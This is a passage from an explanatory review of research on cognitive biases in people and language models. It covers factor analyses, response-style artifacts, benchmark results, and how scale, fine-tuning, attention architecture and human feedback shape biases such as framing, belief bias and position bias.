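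Both accounts predict GPT-4's good performance on base rates, so that result doesn't favour either. An experiment could distinguish them by varying the penalty for a wrong answer while keeping the figures the same. If imitation limited by the penalty for errors is responsible, a higher penalty should reduce base-rate neglect. If noise is responsible, the value of d measured from the model's other probability judgements should predict its answers, and the penalty should make no difference unless it also makes the model process the figures more carefully.

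## Whether biases rise and fall together across people and across models

If one process causes several biases and is stronger in some people than in others, people who show more of one bias should also show more of the others. The same should be true of language models. In people, most correlations between biases are close to zero. There is less evidence on models, and response style can distort it.

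### Correlation and factor analysis

A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of the variation in one score that the other accounts for. If people's anchoring and framing scores had a correlation of 0.8, anchoring would account for 64% of the variation in framing, compared with 4% if the correlation were 0.2.

Factor analysis starts from the correlations between many tests and looks for a few underlying scores, called factors, that would reproduce them. The best-known example is intelligence. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so a single general factor summarises many of the differences between them. A test's loading is its correlation with the factor. If there is only one factor, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Two biases with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 would have a correlation of 0.56, while two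 with loadings of 0.4 and 0.3 would have one of only 0.12.

Both methods need a bias score for each person. Many classic experiments can't provide one because each person gets either the control or the treatment, not both.

### In people, most biases are nearly independent

Teovanović, Knežević and Stankov (2015), in *Individual differences in cognitive biases*, tested 243 undergraduates for seven biases: anchoring, overconfidence, base-rate neglect, hindsight bias, the sunk cost effect, outcome bias (judging a decision by how it turned out) and belief bias (judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it follows).

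To measure anchoring in one person, the researchers asked for an estimate without an anchor, multiplied it by a preset number to get an anchor, and asked again. Someone who moves from 1,000 to 1,200 after seeing an anchor of 1,800 has moved a quarter of the way to the anchor and scores 0.25. To measure outcome bias, they had students rate ten decisions and, a week later, rate the same decisions with different outcomes.

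The students showed all seven biases, but the correlations between them were below 0.20. Factor analysis produced two factors, and even those may not be robust. Teovanović (2016), in *Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases*, argues that we should expect weak correlations because a bias appears where a person's limited time, information and ability meet the demands of a task, and different biases belong to different kinds of task.

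Berthet (2021), in *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases*, got a similar result with 157 French students and eight biases, the same seven plus framing. The largest correlation was 0.22. Six of the 28 correlations were statistically significant, where chance alone would produce one or two, so some of the biases were weakly related. But one of the six was negative, meaning that students with larger framing effects tended to neglect base rates less.

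Two factors accounted for only 22% of the variation in Berthet's data. One was essentially framing by itself. Hindsight bias loaded at 0.53 on the other, anchoring, outcome bias and belief bias loaded at about 0.35, and overconfidence and the sunk cost fallacy loaded near zero. A standard check also suggested the data were poorly suited to factor analysis. *Differences in decisions affected by cognitive biases* reports no correlations between anchoring, framing, outcome bias and the certainty effect, a preference for guaranteed outcomes.

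### Unreliable tests can hide a common cause

Low correlations can also come from bad measurement. A test is reliable if it ranks people in much the same way each time. Psychologists often estimate reliability with Cronbach's alpha, which is higher when people's answers to different questions on a test agree, and they usually want a value of at least 0.70. Random error in either test lowers the correlation between them:

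observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

In Berthet's first study, the reliability (alpha) of the scores was 0.15 for framing and 0.35 for the sunk cost fallacy. With reliability this low, the observed correlation would be only about 0.23 even if the two biases were perfectly correlated. The correlation of −0.03 in the data is therefore weak evidence that the biases are independent.

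A large average effect does not solve this problem. Answers to the sunk cost questions ran from 1 (correct) to 6 (most biased) and averaged 3.73. That is 2.76 standard deviations above the correct answer, a very large effect. But random answers would average 3.5, and students who gave a biased answer to one question were hardly more likely to give one to the next.

Low reliability doesn't explain all the low correlations, though. In the study by Teovanović and colleagues, reliability ranged from 0.66 for hindsight bias to 0.94 for overconfidence, so correcting for it would raise a correlation of 0.20 to no more than 0.3. In a second study, with 104 people, Berthet used more framing questions and made the gain and loss versions less obviously alike. He also measured overconfidence with reasoning problems instead of general knowledge. The reliabilities of framing, overconfidence and outcome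 bias were now between 0.74 and 0.85, but the correlations between them were 0.06, −0.10 and 0.08. Because the sample was small, the true correlations could be about 0.2 higher or lower, but a strong common factor would have shown up.

For many other biases the question is open. *The heuristics-and-biases inventory* (Berthet and de Gardelle, 2023) reviewed 108 studies that measured 41 biases in individuals. Of the 78 studies with several questions per test, only 14 reported reliability. Omission bias and loss aversion, two of the biases on which models and people seem to differ most, had only single-question tests, so no one could check how consistently people show them. Conservatism, which the noise account predicts will rise and fall with subadditivity, also had only single-question tests.

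Even a single named bias may be several tendencies. *On a generality of confirmation bias* used nine measures to examine whether confirmation bias is one tendency or a group of related but independent ones, such as searching for supportive evidence and remembering it better.

### Intelligence and a weak general factor

If biases came mostly from poor reasoning, more intelligent people would show less of every bias, so the biases would correlate across people. In *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability*, Stanovich and West (2008) found in seven studies that many biases had no correlation with cognitive ability, including framing effects, the conjunction fallacy, omission bias and the sunk cost effect. In a further experiment, they found that people with higher ability avoided some other biases, such as belief bias.

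*What intelligence tests miss*, a BPS article from Stanovich's research group, says that framing, anchoring and base-rate neglect are largely independent of intelligence when each person sees only one version of a problem. Such experiments can show whether more able students have a smaller average bias, but not whether someone who anchors more also has a larger framing effect. The participants were also university students, who differ less in ability than the general population, which weakens correlations with ability.

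Some researchers do find a general factor. In two studies reported in *Normative responding on cognitive bias tasks* (Erceg, Galić and Bubić, 2022), a single factor described the results best but explained only a modest share of the variation. It was most strongly linked to numeracy and to actively open-minded thinking, a willingness to consider evidence against one's own view. The factor may therefore reflect skills that help with several of the tests rather than a process that produces the biases. In *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, Burgoyne (2021) notes that tests of rationality are typically logic problems that require people to avoid a misleading shortcut. Someone good at such problems would score well on many of them, even if each shortcut had a different cause.

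Whether a general factor appears also depends on which tests researchers choose. Berthet and de Gardelle describe a 2022 study in which evidence for a general factor disappeared when researchers added four bias tests to a standard set of six decision-making tests. Reliability was also uneven in Erceg and colleagues' studies, with alpha above 0.9 for one kind of base-rate problem but no higher than 0.35 for framing. Their factor therefore provides little evidence about whether framing varies with the other biases.

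### One process can act on different beliefs

Low correlations do not rule out a shared process. *Toward Parsimony in Bias Research* (Oeberst and Imhoff, 2023) traces 17 biases to a basic belief combined with a general tendency to process information in ways that fit what one already believes. These include outcome bias, the bias blind spot (seeing oneself as less biased than others) and hostile media bias (seeing neutral news coverage as slanted against one's own side). Someone who firmly believes in their own fairness might overlook their own biases, while someone attached to a political party might see neutral reporting as an attack.

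These two people could have the same tendency to favour their beliefs but show different biases because their beliefs differ. Suppose that the size of each bias is the strength of this tendency multiplied by the strength of the relevant belief. If the standard deviation across people is 20% of the average for the tendency and 50% of the average for each of two unrelated beliefs, the correlation between the two biases is

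0.2² / (0.2² + 0.5² + 0.2² × 0.5²) = 0.04 / 0.30 ≈ 0.13

Both biases come entirely from the same process, yet their correlation is about as low as those in the human studies. If the percentages were swapped, the correlation would be 0.83. To test Oeberst and Imhoff's proposal, researchers would need to weaken the tendency in an experiment and see whether all the biases shrink, or measure each belief and take it into account. The proposal was also not designed to explain most of the biases in the factor studies.

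A single process could even produce negative correlations. *Weighting Bayesian information in human judgment under uncertainty* attributes many biases to the weights people give to prior knowledge and new evidence. Too much weight on prior knowledge produces conservatism, anchoring and confirmation bias, and too much weight on evidence produces base-rate neglect. If each person had a fixed balance between the two, people who anchor more should neglect base rates less. Berthet's correlation between these biases was slightly positive (0.13), which counts against a strong negative relationship. But if the balance also changes with the task, as the theory holds, then the theory predicts no particular correlation across people.

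### Twenty models and thirty biases

The benchmark by Malberg and colleagues can be used to look for a common factor in models. They tested 20 models from eight developers on 30 biases. Each bias had one basic test, which they adapted to 200 management scenarios with five versions per scenario, for 30,000 tests in total. They reversed the order of the answer options in a random half of the tests.

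For most biases, the score is the difference between the two answers divided by the larger one, and it is positive when the difference is in the usual human direction. On a 7-point scale, a one-step shift scores 0.50 between options 1 and 2, 0.20 between 4 and 5, and 0.14 between 6 and 7. A model that tends to choose low numbers will therefore get larger scores for the same shifts, which could make all the biases scored this way look stronger.

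Most average scores were positive. Only status quo bias and the disposition effect, the tendency to sell investments that have gained value and keep those that have lost it, were strongly negative. A negative score on either means the model prefers change, so one general preference for change could have reversed both. But that preference should also have reversed escalation of commitment (sticking with an earlier investment), which was not strongly negative.

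Malberg and colleagues grouped models that had similar scores on 30 biases. Some groups contained models from the same family, such as Google's Gemma models, and others contained models of similar size. Four of the largest models also ended up close together. The grouping shows which models resemble each other, but not which biases go together. Two models could have very similar scores on all 30 biases because they had the same training, even if each bias had a separate cause.

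The published averages allow a rough check for a common factor, calculated here for eight of the ten biases with the highest average scores: anchoring, loss aversion, hindsight bias, information bias, survivorship bias, the halo effect, the bandwagon effect and hyperbolic discounting. Across the 20 models, the 28 correlations between these biases average 0.17. If a single factor produced these correlations and all eight biases loaded on it equally, it would account for 17% of the variation.

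Even this weak relationship depends mostly on one model. Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest of the 20, scored below average on all eight biases and failed to choose an answer in 33% of the benchmark's tests. Without it, the average correlation falls to 0.05. A model that can't do the task properly scores low on many biases at once, which looks like a common factor but has little to do with the process behind any of the biases.

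An average correlation near zero is evidence against one strong factor that raises all eight biases together, but smaller groups of biases could still be related, and some biases may even rise as others fall. With Llama 3.2 1B excluded, models with more survivorship bias (judging from the successes and overlooking the failures) tended to show less of the halo effect (letting one good quality influence the judgement of others), with a correlation of −0.55. However, this is one correlation picked out of 28, so it could easily be due to chance.

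With only 20 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be statistically significant. Thirty biases form 435 pairs, and about 22 of them would pass that threshold by chance. The threshold should be higher, because related models are not independent cases. Five of the 20 are Llama models, and models with similar pretraining may share biases for that reason alone. If each developer's models were identical, there would be only eight independent cases, and the threshold would be 0.71.

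Malberg and colleagues also give each model an overall score that ignores the direction of its biases. Inconsistency raises this score too, so a higher score does not necessarily mean that a model is more susceptible to bias in general. The 20 models scored between 0.32 and 0.41, while a program that chose its answers at random scored 0.54. The random program had no bias in either direction, but its random shifts counted as bias because the score ignores direction.

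### Models differ mainly in response style

Besides incompetence and shared training, response style could create a common factor. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, compared 56 fine-tuned models with 20,993 people on a 300-item personality questionnaire. Some items are worded in the opposite direction to the trait they measure, so someone who worries a lot should agree with "I worry about things" and disagree with "I keep my cool". A respondent who habitually chooses high numbers will agree with both.

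On a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 is the midpoint, Meyer and colleagues calculate

trait = 3 + (average answer to items towards the trait − average answer to items away from it) / 2

response style = (average answer to items towards the trait + average answer to items away from it) / 2 − 3

The following invented respondents would look identical to anyone who only asked whether they worry.

| | "I worry about things" | "I keep my cool" | Trait | Response style |
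|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxious person | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Model that favours high numbers | 4 | 4 | 3 | +1 |

Scores on the two kinds of item should correlate negatively if respondents differ mainly in the trait, and positively if they differ mainly in response style. For neuroticism, the correlation was −0.82 in people and +0.68 in models. Across the five traits the questionnaire measures, response style accounted for 9% to 16% of the differences between people but 81% to 90% of those between models. The correlations among models remained positive after excluding five models that gave the same number for all 300 items.

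Response style can also make a test look reliable. Meyer and colleagues analysed 29 tests of personality and risk-taking, some of which involved choices between gambles. When all or nearly all items were scored in the same direction, alpha in models was between 0.85 and 0.96, normally considered excellent. When half the items were scored in each direction, the average correlation between items fell to about zero. In people, unreliable tests can hide a real common factor, but in models, a test can look highly reliable while mostly measuring a habit of choosing one end of the scale.

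A general tendency to agree does not explain these results, because some models tended to choose high numbers and others low ones. Random variation does not explain them either, because each model's tendency towards high or low numbers was fairly stable across similar tests. This tendency was weaker in the ten commercial models, which included versions of Claude and GPT-5.4, but still stronger than in the average person. The study did not test cognitive biases or pretrained models without fine-tuning, so the figure of 81% to 90% may not apply to them. But the tendency was stronger on tests of risk-taking, which are more similar to bias tests, than on the personality questionnaire.

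### How response style could distort bias scores

Two unrelated biases can seem to rise together if the most biased answer on both tests is at the high end of the scale, as it was in Berthet's sunk cost test. A model that favours high numbers will then seem to have more of both biases. If response style accounts for 85% of the variance between models on each test, the two scores will have a correlation of 0.85. If the biased answer is at the low end of just one of the scales, the correlation becomes −0.85, and models with more of one bias will seem to have less of the other.

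Reversed scales can also create a false dissociation, where one change seems to affect two biases differently. Suppose further training makes a model choose answers one point higher on every question, without changing how it weighs losses, evidence or past costs. A bias will appear to grow by a point if the biased answer is at the top of the scale, and to shrink by a point if it is at the bottom. A researcher who measured one bias of each kind could easily conclude that they have separate mechanisms.

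Subtracting the control answer from the treatment answer removes most of this problem, but not when answers reach the end of the scale. On a 7-point scale, a model that favours higher numbers might give a control answer of 6 instead of 5, so a bias that would have raised its answer by two points can only raise it by one. This could shrink the measured effects of many biases at once, which would again look like a common factor.

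Differences in format may partly explain why human biases seem so independent. Aczel, Bago and colleagues (2015) point out in *Measuring Individual Differences in Decision Biases* that psychologists developed the classic tests separately, so their formats vary greatly. Benchmarks for models usually test many biases in one format, which makes the scores easier to compare but also more likely to correlate because of response style.

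Reversing every scale isn't enough to separate response style from bias, and it left the pattern almost unchanged in Meyer and colleagues' tests. They suggest reversing the scale for only half of the items in each test, but they have not yet tried this. A factor analysis of cognitive biases across models would need this kind of balance, several different tests of each bias, and many unrelated models. Neither Meyer and colleagues' study nor Malberg and colleagues' main results include such an analysis, so neither provides a model counterpart to the human factor studies.

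## How training, architecture and scale affect different biases

Finished models differ in size, training and response style, so correlations between their biases are weak evidence about causes. Researchers can learn more by changing one of these factors and measuring several biases before and after. Between 2022 and 2024, larger models became better at judging probabilities but more human-like in choosing between gambles.

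### What a dissociation can show

In a dissociation, one factor changes one bias and leaves another unchanged or moves it the opposite way. This is better evidence of separate causes than a difference in the size of the biases, because a single process, such as sharpening, can make one bias larger than in people and another smaller. If one quantity drives two biases and both grow with it, anything that raises the quantity must raise both. That explanation is wrong if larger models show more of one bias and less of the other.

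Other single-process explanations can fit the same result. A bias that seems not to respond may already be as strong as the test can measure. Two biases may also depend on the same quantity in opposite ways. On the noise account, for example, less noise shrinks conservatism but slightly enlarges the framing effect, so a researcher would see a dissociation even though only the noise had changed.

A bias can grow and then shrink as a single ability improves. In *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, Hagendorff and Fabi (2023) gave models 150 puzzles with tempting wrong answers and 50 questions that contained a false assumption. In one puzzle, a rice cooker and a food processor cost $200 together, and the food processor costs $40 more. The tempting price for the rice cooker is $160, but the correct one is $80. The earliest models mostly gave answers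 that were neither tempting nor correct. Among larger models, BLOOM gave the tempting answer 56% of the time, LLaMA 63% and the biggest GPT-3 models about 85%. The error had almost disappeared by GPT-4, which was right 97% of the time, compared with 79.5% for ChatGPT and 10.5% for the last of those GPT-3 models.

A model has to understand a puzzle a little to be drawn to the tempting wrong answer, and somewhat better to avoid it. If the wrong answer is harder to recognize in one puzzle than in another, the same improvement could make a model more biased on the harder puzzle and less biased on the easier one.

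Changing two factors, such as model size and instructions, gives a stricter test of whether two biases depend on a single quantity. Suppose they do, and a small increase in that quantity weakens bias A and strengthens bias B. A small decrease would then do the reverse, and no small change would weaken both unless one of the biases was at its peak. So if increasing model size weakens A and strengthens B, but a new instruction weakens both, the biases probably depend on at least two quantities.

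### Human-like preferences and rational beliefs

*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2025) shows the clearest dissociation between biases by model size and generation. It tested 12 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families on 16 classic questions. Six were about preferences, such as which gamble to take or whether to wait for a larger payment. Ten were about beliefs, including base rates, the conjunction fallacy, anchoring and overconfidence. Each model answered each question 100 times at a temperature of 0.5.

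In one preference question, you receive $1,000 and choose between another $500 for certain and a 50% chance of another $1,000. Then you receive $2,000 and choose between losing $500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. In total, both choices are between $1,500 for certain and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the certain gain but gamble on the loss. Bini and colleagues classified that combination as human-like, and taking the certain option both times as rational. They classified the answers to every question as human-like, rational or neither.

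The table counts the questions on which a statistically clear majority of a model's answers were of each kind.

| Model | Preferences, human-like (of 6) | Preferences, rational (of 6) | Beliefs, human-like (of 10) | Beliefs, rational (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 2 | 5 | 5 |

These are the large, newer models. Bini and colleagues compared each with a smaller model of the same generation and with an older one. Claude 2 was human-like on one preference question, the small Claude 3 Haiku on three and Claude 3 Opus on four. On beliefs, Gemini 1.0 Pro was rational on two questions, the small Gemini 1.5 Flash on five and Gemini 1.5 Pro on all ten. Across the four families, the shares of answers changed as follows, in percentage points:

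| Comparison | Preferences, rational | Preferences, human-like | Beliefs, rational | Beliefs, human-like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From older to newer | −23 | +27 | +41 | −33 |
| From smaller to larger | −33 | +22 | +24 | −16 |

All of these changes were statistically significant except the 22-point rise. Compared with GPT models, Gemini models gave rational answers to preference questions 23 points less often, and Llama models gave rational answers to belief questions 25 points less often.

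Bini and colleagues' comparison by size may not isolate the effect of size. They treat GPT-4o as the smaller version of GPT-4, but OpenAI has not published the size of either, and GPT-4o is newer and scores slightly higher on a standard test of knowledge. They also define a "human-like" answer as the irrational answer that people give most often, so a model that gives it every time is more uniform than people are. This label does not measure the size of a bias against a human baseline.

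Some of the results also depend on the question. GPT-4 chose to gamble rather than accept a certain loss in all 100 runs of Bini and colleagues' $2,000 question, but it chose the certain loss in Chen and colleagues' problems. The amounts and prompts differed, and the version of GPT-4 probably did too. Bini and colleagues also put both halves of their question into one prompt, so the model could compare them.

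### Forecasts and investments

Famous questions may be in the training text, so Bini and colleagues added two tasks from recent economics experiments. On these, they could test only the GPT, Claude and Gemini models that accept images, three large and three small.

In the forecasting task, a model received a chart of 40 past values and predicted the next ones. Each value was the previous value times a fixed number between 0 and 1, called the persistence, plus a random shock. If the persistence is 0.2 and the last value was 50, the best forecast is 10, and a forecast of 30 implies a persistence of 0.6. People overestimate persistence, most of all when it is low, and so did the three small models. The large models' forecasts for the next value implied a persistence close to the true one.

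Although the large models had rational beliefs about the next value, they overestimated persistence when they forecast five steps ahead, as people also do. Their short forecasts also became more biased when the prompt described the equation behind the series, whereas this description made no difference to people in the original experiment.

In the investment task, models looked at price charts of 1,000 stocks and decided how much of a fixed sum to put into each. People invest more when the most eye-catching parts of a chart show gains. Bini and colleagues report that larger models are more human-like here, because their investments depended more positively on this measure of visual salience. That description is too generous, because only Claude 3 Opus leaned the way people do. Adding up the published coefficients gives +0.017 for Claude 3 Opus, −0.002 for GPT-4 and −0.008 for Gemini 1.5 Pro.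 The latter two were closer to the human pattern than their smaller versions, at −0.011 and −0.030, but still leaned the opposite way.

### Telling a model to be rational

Bini and colleagues then added a sentence asking each model to think of itself as a rational investor who maximises expected utility. The share of rational answers rose by 4.3 percentage points on preference questions and by 3.3 points on belief questions. Asking each model to think of itself as an ordinary retail investor lowered the share by 3.9 points on preference questions and had no clear effect on belief questions.

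Longer instructions did not help. On three questions about gambles, a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility worked no better than the single-sentence instruction. A summary of common human mistakes, with an instruction to avoid them, reduced rational answers by 29 points and raised human-like ones by 20. Similarly, Yechiam and Tarabeih found that GPT-4o became more loss-averse after reading about loss aversion.

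As models got larger, their preferences became less rational and their beliefs more rational, while the single sentence made both more rational. By the two-factor test, this suggests more than one quantity is involved. The evidence is weak, though, because the sentence's effect on beliefs was not significant at the 0.05 level.

### Two causes or one?

Bini and colleagues suggest a separate cause for each trend. Preferences may become more human-like because developers rely more on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that human raters like. Beliefs may become more rational because more data and computing power help a model find the correct statistical answer. They tested neither idea, and all 12 models were trained with human feedback, so the study could not compare them with models trained without it.

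One process, memorization, could also produce both trends. A textbook that discusses the conjunction fallacy gives the correct answer, whereas one that discusses gambles mostly reports what people choose. A larger model that memorized both books better would become more rational about beliefs and more human-like in its preferences. However, memorization is a poor explanation for the forecasting results, because that task used newly generated series.

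The 12 models date from 2022 to 2024, and later results do not fully follow the trend. Kraishan tested newer models and found that they showed anchoring in the same direction as humans but the reverse of human loss aversion, which is a bias in preferences. That is nearly the opposite of what the earlier trend would predict, although Kraishan's anchoring items ask for a budget decision rather than a factual estimate. The classic questions may also make models' beliefs look more rational than they are. All four large models in Bini and colleagues' study solved the conjunction problem every time, but the newer GPT-5 sometimes broke the conjunction rule on another set of problems.

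### Biases that appear with fine-tuning

Training matters as well as size and generation. In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) compared pretrained models with versions fine-tuned to follow instructions. They tested the certainty effect, belief bias and the decoy effect, in which adding a clearly inferior option makes a similar but better one more popular. For example, someone choosing between a cheap phone and a good one may lean towards the good one after seeing a third phone that is worse than the good one and costs more.

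Their score is the share of answers that choose a target option in the treatment, minus that share in the control. For belief bias, the target is the correct answer, and the control uses arguments about invented things such as "zints". The "valid" score is the rise in correct answers when a valid argument has a believable conclusion. The "invalid" score is the rise when an invalid argument has an unbelievable conclusion. Judging arguments by whether their conclusions are believable gives the correct answer in both cases, so human-like bias makes both scores positive.

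| Model | Certainty effect | Belief bias, valid | Belief bias, invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, pretrained | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| GPT-3.5, instruction-tuned | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| GPT-3.5, with human feedback as well | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| T5, pretrained | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| T5, instruction-tuned | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Mistral, pretrained | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Mistral, instruction-tuned | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

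The fine-tuned models showed much more bias than the pretrained ones, which showed little. Cheung and colleagues later found a similar pattern in Llama 3.1, where only the chatbot version showed omission bias. Between the two GPT-3.5 models, the certainty effect rose by 0.43, while the belief scores rose by only 0.02 and 0.10. This fits the idea that human feedback acts mainly on preferences, but OpenAI has not disclosed everything that changed between those models.

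A comparison of GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 complicates the division of biases into preferences and beliefs, because two biases that both concern preferences moved in opposite directions. When the prompt included one example, GPT-4 had a smaller certainty effect than GPT-3.5 (0.20 against 0.43) but a larger decoy effect when the target was the more expensive product (0.38 against 0.00).

The decoy results also show that a habit of choosing the last option can look like a reversal of the human bias. Pretrained GPT-3 scored −0.15 and −0.17 because it chose the last option almost every time. The options appeared in every order, so the target came last in half of the two-option questions and a third of the three-option ones. A model that always picks the last option will therefore score 1/3 − 1/2, or −0.17, whatever the products are.

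A pretrained model can also have a bias that the test misses. When Itzhak and colleagues showed pretrained Mistral a few unrelated examples of the question format, its certainty effect rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the level of the fine-tuned version. Fine-tuning may therefore sometimes reveal a bias instead of creating it, though this can't explain all the differences between pretrained and fine-tuned models, because the effect stayed low in the other pretrained models.

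### Swapping the fine-tuning data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, studied two models with public training data, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, to find out whether pretraining or finetuning affects biases more. They measured 32 biases, 30 from the benchmark by Malberg and colleagues plus the certainty effect and belief bias.

To measure the effect of chance, the researchers fine-tuned OLMo and T5 three times each on their usual instruction data, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the order of the examples and the starting values of the newly trained weights. Bias scores varied slightly more between seeds than scores on a test of knowledge did, and a few changed sign. Status quo bias in OLMo was −0.53, −0.44 and +0.27, and the endowment effect in T5 was +0.34, −0.37 and −0.51. Anyone who compares two models after a single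 training run of each could mistake this variation for a dissociation. Averages over the three seeds were more dependable, and their correlations with the scores of the developers' own fine-tuned models were 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5.

The researchers then swapped the instruction data, training OLMo on Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks normally used for T5, and T5 on Tulu-2, a set of conversations normally used for OLMo. Training each model on each dataset with three seeds produced 12 models. If instruction data determined the biases, models trained on the same data should have similar scores, but if pretraining did, each model's biases should change little after the swap.

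The researchers represented each model as a list of 32 bias scores. They then compared the two groupings with a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when models are much closer to their own group than to the other. The score was 0.104 when they grouped the models by pretraining, 0.028 by instruction data and 0.014 at random. Two models with the same pretraining were 1.18 apart on average, and two with different pretraining were 1.33 apart. The average distance was 1.24 for two models with the same instruction data and 1.28 for two with different instruction data.

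Pretraining therefore mattered more than instruction data, but the groups overlapped heavily. Models with the same pretraining were almost as far apart as models with different pretraining. "Pretraining" here also covers everything that differed before fine-tuning, and OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as training text.

The researchers used a form of fine-tuning that trains only a limited set of added weights, which could exaggerate the influence of pretraining. But six models that other groups built from Llama 2 and Mistral with full fine-tuning gave a similar result, with silhouette scores of 0.096 for pretraining and 0.014 for instruction data.

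The two studies are compatible because fine-tuning can be necessary for a bias to appear in a model's answers, while the pretrained model influences which biases appear and in which direction.

### Could a habit of answering "invalid" explain the opposite changes?

Itzhak and colleagues chose OLMo and T5 because fine-tuning had changed some of their biases in opposite directions. These are the scores of the developers' own versions:

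| Bias | OLMo, before and after | T5, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 to −0.13 | 0.09 to 0.17 |
| Belief bias, valid | 0.04 to −0.32 | −0.03 to 0.50 |
| Belief bias, invalid | 0.00 to 0.53 | 0.03 to 0.39 |

Within OLMo, the two belief scores also moved in opposite directions. This looks like a dissociation between two forms of one bias, but a habit of answering "invalid" could also produce it. The habit would cancel out between treatment and control only if it were equally strong in both. Suppose a model ignores logic and says "invalid" to 40% of arguments about invented things and 80% of arguments about real ones. Its valid score would be 0.20 − 0.60 = −0.40, and its invalid score would be 0.80 − 0.40 = +0.40.

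The scores can be split much as Meyer and colleagues split personality scores:

belief effect = (invalid score + valid score) / 2

shift towards "invalid" = (invalid score − valid score) / 2

For OLMo, this gives a belief effect of about 0.11 and a shift towards "invalid" of about 0.43. For T5, the belief effect is about 0.45 and the shift is −0.06. So OLMo's results look mostly like a tendency to call real-world arguments invalid, whereas T5's do not. This is an inference from the published scores, and neither study tested for such a tendency. Because the believable answer was always correct in these comparisons, T5's belief effect could also reflect better reasoning about familiar things.

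A preference for a position can't explain OLMo's negative certainty effect score, because the options appeared in every order. Chance in training might explain it, since the score ranged from −0.15 to +0.16 across three seeds with OLMo's usual data. The valid belief score was far steadier. It was negative in all six new OLMo models and positive in all six T5 models, regardless of training data.

### A shared origin is not a shared mechanism

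Even if all 32 biases came from pretraining, they might not share one mechanism. A model also learns both French grammar and multiplication in pretraining, and damage to one need not affect the other. The swap experiment compared whole patterns of bias, and two pretrained models can differ on each bias for a different reason. Belief bias followed pretraining in all 12 models, while the certainty effect changed sign between seeds in both OLMo and T5, which suggests that fine-tuning does not affect the two equally. To show a common mechanism, researchers would have to change part of pretraining and find that several biases changed together as predicted.

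*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026), a survey of research on models' errors, traces cognitive biases to three sources: human errors in the pretraining text, the network's architecture, and feedback from biased raters. These sources should not affect every bias equally. Architecture, for instance, is a natural explanation for order effects but not for a preference for inaction.

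### Order effects from the arrangement of attention

In each layer of a language model, a mechanism called attention updates every token with a weighted mixture of information from other tokens. Most chatbots use causal masking, which lets a token draw only on itself and the tokens before it. Early tokens can therefore influence much more of the text than late ones.

The first token's advantage grows with depth. If each of three tokens draws equally on itself and the tokens before it, the last token is an equal mix of all three after one layer. But the second token is now half first token, so after another layer the last token is 61% first token, 28% second and 11% third. This preference arises without any text about human psychology. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) proves a general version of the result, and finds that position encoding, the part of the network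 that tracks word order, partly offsets the preference by giving nearby tokens more weight.

In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) also account for each layer passing on a copy of the token's earlier state. Together, these influences often produce a U-shaped pattern, where the beginning and end of a text count most. This helps explain why models overlook information in the middle of long documents. *Mitigate Position Bias in Large Language Models via Scaling a Single Dimension* (2024) links the problem to particular values inside the network that rise or fall steadily with a token's position.

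This could contribute to order effects, such as GPT-4 changing its diagnoses when the same facts were presented in a different order, and perhaps to anchoring, since the anchor usually comes before the question. It doesn't obviously explain why a model would prefer inaction, or treat a sure gain differently from a sure loss.

Training can largely overcome the architectural tendency. Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) measured two biases in four related models. One was a preference for the first option in multiple-choice science questions, scored so that 0 means no preference. The other was reliance on stereotypes when a question about two people lacked the information needed to answer it, scored as the share of answers that matched the stereotype minus the share that went against it.

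| Salamandra model | First-option preference | Stereotype reliance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters, pretrained | 0.79 | 0.02 |
| 7 billion, pretrained | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| 2 billion, instruction-tuned | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 7 billion, instruction-tuned | 0.01 | 0.15 |

Greater size and instruction tuning both reduced the preference for the first option and increased the reliance on stereotypes. This is a dissociation between the two biases within one model family, but a single growing ability could explain it. A model that barely understands a question may fall back on the first option, while a model that understands it better pays attention to the people described and can then apply a stereotype to them. The models' accuracy supports this reading. When the text contained the answer, the smallest pretrained model found it 54% of the time and the largest tuned model 92%. When the text did not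 contain the answer, all four models almost never chose the correct option, "unknown".

### Caution from human feedback

Omission bias more likely comes from human feedback than from architecture. If raters object more strongly to advice that causes harm than to advice that fails to prevent it, the reward will favour inaction. Training on that reward would make a model more cautious in moral dilemmas without changing how it handles base rates.

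Song and colleagues argue that models take over their raters' biases, but this does not fully fit Cheung and colleagues' everyday dilemmas, where the models showed an omission bias that people did not. Raters may judge a chatbot's advice by stricter standards than they apply to their own decisions, in which case the bias would come from the rating task rather than from ordinary human judgement. Researchers could test this directly by training two copies of the same model on feedback that differed only in how heavily it penalised harmful action, then measuring omission bias and a bias that caution should not affect, such as base-rate neglect.

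### Does social bias grow with each generation?

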